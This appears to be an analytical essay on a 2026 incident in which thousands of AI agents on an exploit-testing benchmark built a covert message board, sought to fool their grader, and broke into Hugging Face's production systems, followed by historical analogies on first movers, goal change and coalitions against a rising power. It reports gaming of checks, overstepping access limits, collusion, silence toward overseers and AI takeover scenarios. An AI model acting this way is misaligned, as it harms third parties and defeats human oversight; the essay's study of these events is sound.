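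OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or one another. In the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's computers, where they reached production systems and some private data.

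Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although this model had also taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and expect they missed others.

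Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automatic marker to read their records and fail them for cheating, so they started looking for ways to fool it. Hugging Face seemed a promising place to learn how the marker worked. OpenAI's marker didn't read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

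An AI system classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its work in detail.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the marker or learn how it worked | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
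| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To restart the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn about the marker, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but on either account the agents broke in to get a good score. Two-thirds also wanted equipment or login details, which fits Omohundro's claim that agents with almost any goal will seek resources. Neither account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake.

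### Refusals and sacrifices

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent refused to take part. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third was considering emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, but decided against it when another agent objected. Such restraint was rare. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, but reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued.

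None of the agents reported the attack to a human. In the earlier example of a conspiracy, each member had an independent 5% chance of exposing it. If that had been true of these 700 agents, the chance of them all staying silent would have been less than one in a thousand trillion. The agents weren't independent, since about 95% of those involved were copies of the same unreleased model and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They may also have had no easy way to contact anyone. Still, the incident is a reason not to count on copies of a model to report one another.

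Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. One had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run early, but was persuaded. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the agents that volunteered, it believed the marker would fail it whatever it did.

An agent can make such a sacrifice without caring much about others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing and can give this up to raise the chances of 700 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point each. The expected number of passes among the others rises by 0.7, while its own falls by 0.01. The agent will volunteer if it values another agent's success at 1.5% of its own. An agent with a better chance of passing would need to care more. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt shortly before handing in its work,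 because it thought the risk to its score was too great.

### How well the agents worked together

The agents were surprisingly well organised. They divided up the work, kept mailboxes and agreed on ways to tell each other to stop. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. The researchers saw little sign of agents leaving work to others.

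But some agents ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

This is weak evidence that superintelligences would bargain easily. The agents came from one developer and had no real conflict of interest, since one agent could pass without making another fail. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and found that the unreleased model had sometimes learned to use improvised channels as well. A paperclip maximiser and a rival from another company would have different training and want the same matter for different purposes.

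The incident is better evidence on whether a single system could keep its copies working together. Many of these agents had different tasks, and none had been told to cooperate, yet over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing joined it. These agents weren't a random sample, because most agents in the tests never used the board. But the result suggests that a leading system made up of many copies might coordinate much better than a coalition of systems from different developers.

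### Persistence in a goal

The agents often ran for days and changed their plans many times, from solving the task to faking an answer to breaking into another company. Most kept trying to get a good score, as a fixed-goal agent does when something blocks it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had harder tasks or more time to think.

The systems followed the rules much less faithfully. They were told to use one particular flaw in each program and that other methods would fail. Most treated this restriction as an obstacle, so a developer who wants to give a system a fixed goal has to include in that goal the limits on how to pursue it.

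The sacrifices are harder to explain. An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing by giving up its remaining chance, however small. Perhaps the agents' goal was broader than it looked, or they took requests from other agents as instructions, or they had picked up in training a habit of helping. The first explanation would mean a fixed goal that observers had described wrongly, while the second would be closer to goal drift. The agents' written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right.

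Brennan and colleagues point out that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. OpenAI's review of its training suggests a partial explanation. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward. Over the course of one of the training runs behind the unreleased model, agents probed their surroundings more often and made more serious use of unauthorised channels. This fits the worry about breeding AI systems for ability, since a developer that rewards success will also reward cheating that it fails to notice. The outside investigators didn't check this explanation, because the training was beyond the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

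OpenAI also says that the models were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems in a later test that used its normal product software and instructions. So the models' behaviour depended heavily on their situation, which is another reason to doubt that they had a settled final goal.

### Speed of attack

Less than three days after the message board opened, the agents had control of one of Hugging Face's production computers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, about two days later. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

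In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a leader that was seven weeks ahead and could disable its rivals in three days would have plenty of time. But the agents never tried to disable Hugging Face permanently, and the company recovered. A rival superintelligence would also be much harder to surprise than a company that didn't know an attack was coming.

The incident gives reason to doubt that developers will learn from their mistakes in time. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged similar behaviour on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the tests. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. It fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to send messages.

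### Companies that entered a market first

AI developers have been competing for only a few years, but economists have studied first movers for much longer. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described several ways the first company in a market can stay ahead. It may learn to make the product more cheaply, take scarce resources first, or win customers who then find it inconvenient to switch. They also listed disadvantages. Later companies can copy the pioneer's ideas without paying for its research, and they can wait to see what customers want. The pioneer may also be slow to adapt when technology changes.

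Studies at the time suggested that pioneers had larger advantages, holding nearly 30% of their markets on average. But these studies mostly used data on companies still in business. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports from when each market began, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, and they still led in only 11% of the categories.

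Survivor bias explains much of the difference. If 47 of 100 pioneers fail and the other 53 have an average share of 19%, the average for all 100 is about 10%, counting the failures as zero. Someone who looks only at the survivors will see a figure almost twice as high. People add to the bias when they forget the failures and call a later success the pioneer. Many people think Pampers was the first disposable nappy, for example, but a brand called Chux had gone on sale decades earlier.

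Golder and Tellis found that the companies leading each market during its early growth did much better than the pioneers. These early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and only 8% of them failed. But this comparison also favours the winners, since a company had to succeed to count as an early leader. It shows that being first is often not enough, but not that entering later is better.

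The reasons for early success apply fairly well to AI developers. A leader can buy up chips and electricity, attract the best researchers and learn from its users, while its rivals can copy its methods. The failure rate applies less well, because a superintelligence might be able to attack its competitors and help design its successor, which a new kind of nappy can't do. A superintelligence also wouldn't have 13 years of safety if a rival could disarm it in a month. The record of pioneers is evidence against assuming that the first system will win through ordinary commerce, but it is little guide to what a system that can attack would achieve.

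Survivorship bias also affects the case for changing goals. The claim by dawnstrata that flexible goals are a universal feature of successful thinking organisms leaves out the unsuccessful ones. If the organisms that died out also had flexible goals, flexibility wouldn't explain why the others survived.

### Organisations that change their purpose

If changing goals helps an agent to survive, organisations that change their purpose might outlast those that don't. This is hard to test because organisations that survive longer have more time to change. Suppose that each year a company has a 5% chance of closing and a 5% chance of adopting a new purpose, and that changing purpose does not affect survival. Companies that never change will still last about ten years on average, and those that do will last about 30. A sound study therefore has to compare companies of the same age that have and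 have not yet changed their purpose.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that changing an organisation's core features, such as its mission, temporarily makes it more likely to fail, because its staff have to learn new work and outsiders no longer know what to expect of it. In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this idea on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They found that major changes raised a newspaper's risk of closing, especially if it was old, and that the extra risk then declined.

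Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism*, studied 631 private American colleges that had traditionally taught the liberal arts. Many added courses that prepared students for particular jobs, which went against what such colleges were supposed to stand for. This didn't harm their enrolment or survival, and often helped. The colleges were responding to growing student demand for these courses, so whether a change suits an organisation's circumstances may matter more than whether the organisation changes.

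Neither study really measures a change of final goal. A college that starts teaching accounting may do so in order to go on teaching philosophy. Changing course may also have very different disadvantages for an AI system. A newspaper has to persuade its staff and readers to accept a new direction, while an AI system might be able to update every copy of itself overnight. So these studies offer little support to either side, beyond suggesting that changing course has some disadvantages.

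### States facing a rising power

The history of states is the best source of evidence about coalitions. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate, the others tend to build up their own strength or join forces to stop it. The usual examples come from modern Europe, where no state conquered all the others. Millidge was thinking of the same period when he suggested that AI systems might form alliances against a leading system.

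In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues looked at eight other cases covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. Threatened states often tried to resist, but many attempts failed. Assyria came to dominate the ancient Near East, Rome defeated its rivals around the Mediterranean one after another, and the state of Qin conquered the whole of China in 221 BC.

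Wohlforth and colleagues give several reasons. Each state wanted the others to do the fighting, and it often wasn't clear until too late which power was the greatest threat. States also had trouble copying the reforms that had made their rival strong, because the reforms could threaten the people who held power at home. This last reason is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, because a ruler who could see what worked might still be unable to do it.

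The studies also suggest that a rising state's success depended on whether it could govern what it conquered. Suppose one state has 20% of total military strength and eight others have 10% each. If it gains the full strength of every state it defeats, it will be stronger than the remaining states combined after four conquests. If it gains nothing from them, it will need seven. An empire that has trouble ruling its conquests therefore gives the others more time to unite.

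Eight cases are too few to reliably estimate how often coalitions would fail among AI systems, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. Some of the obstacles might be smaller for AI systems, which could communicate instantly, might detect a growing threat sooner, and wouldn't need to protect a ruling class from reform. A paperclip maximiser that found a better way to organise its factories could adopt it.

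But conquest might be easier too. Rome had to send governors, build roads and put down revolts, whereas an AI system that seized a rival's computers might be able to fill them with copies of itself within hours, gaining nearly the full strength of each rival it defeated. If its copies cooperated as readily as OpenAI's agents did, while its opponents distrusted one another as states have, the opponents would have very little time to form a coalition.
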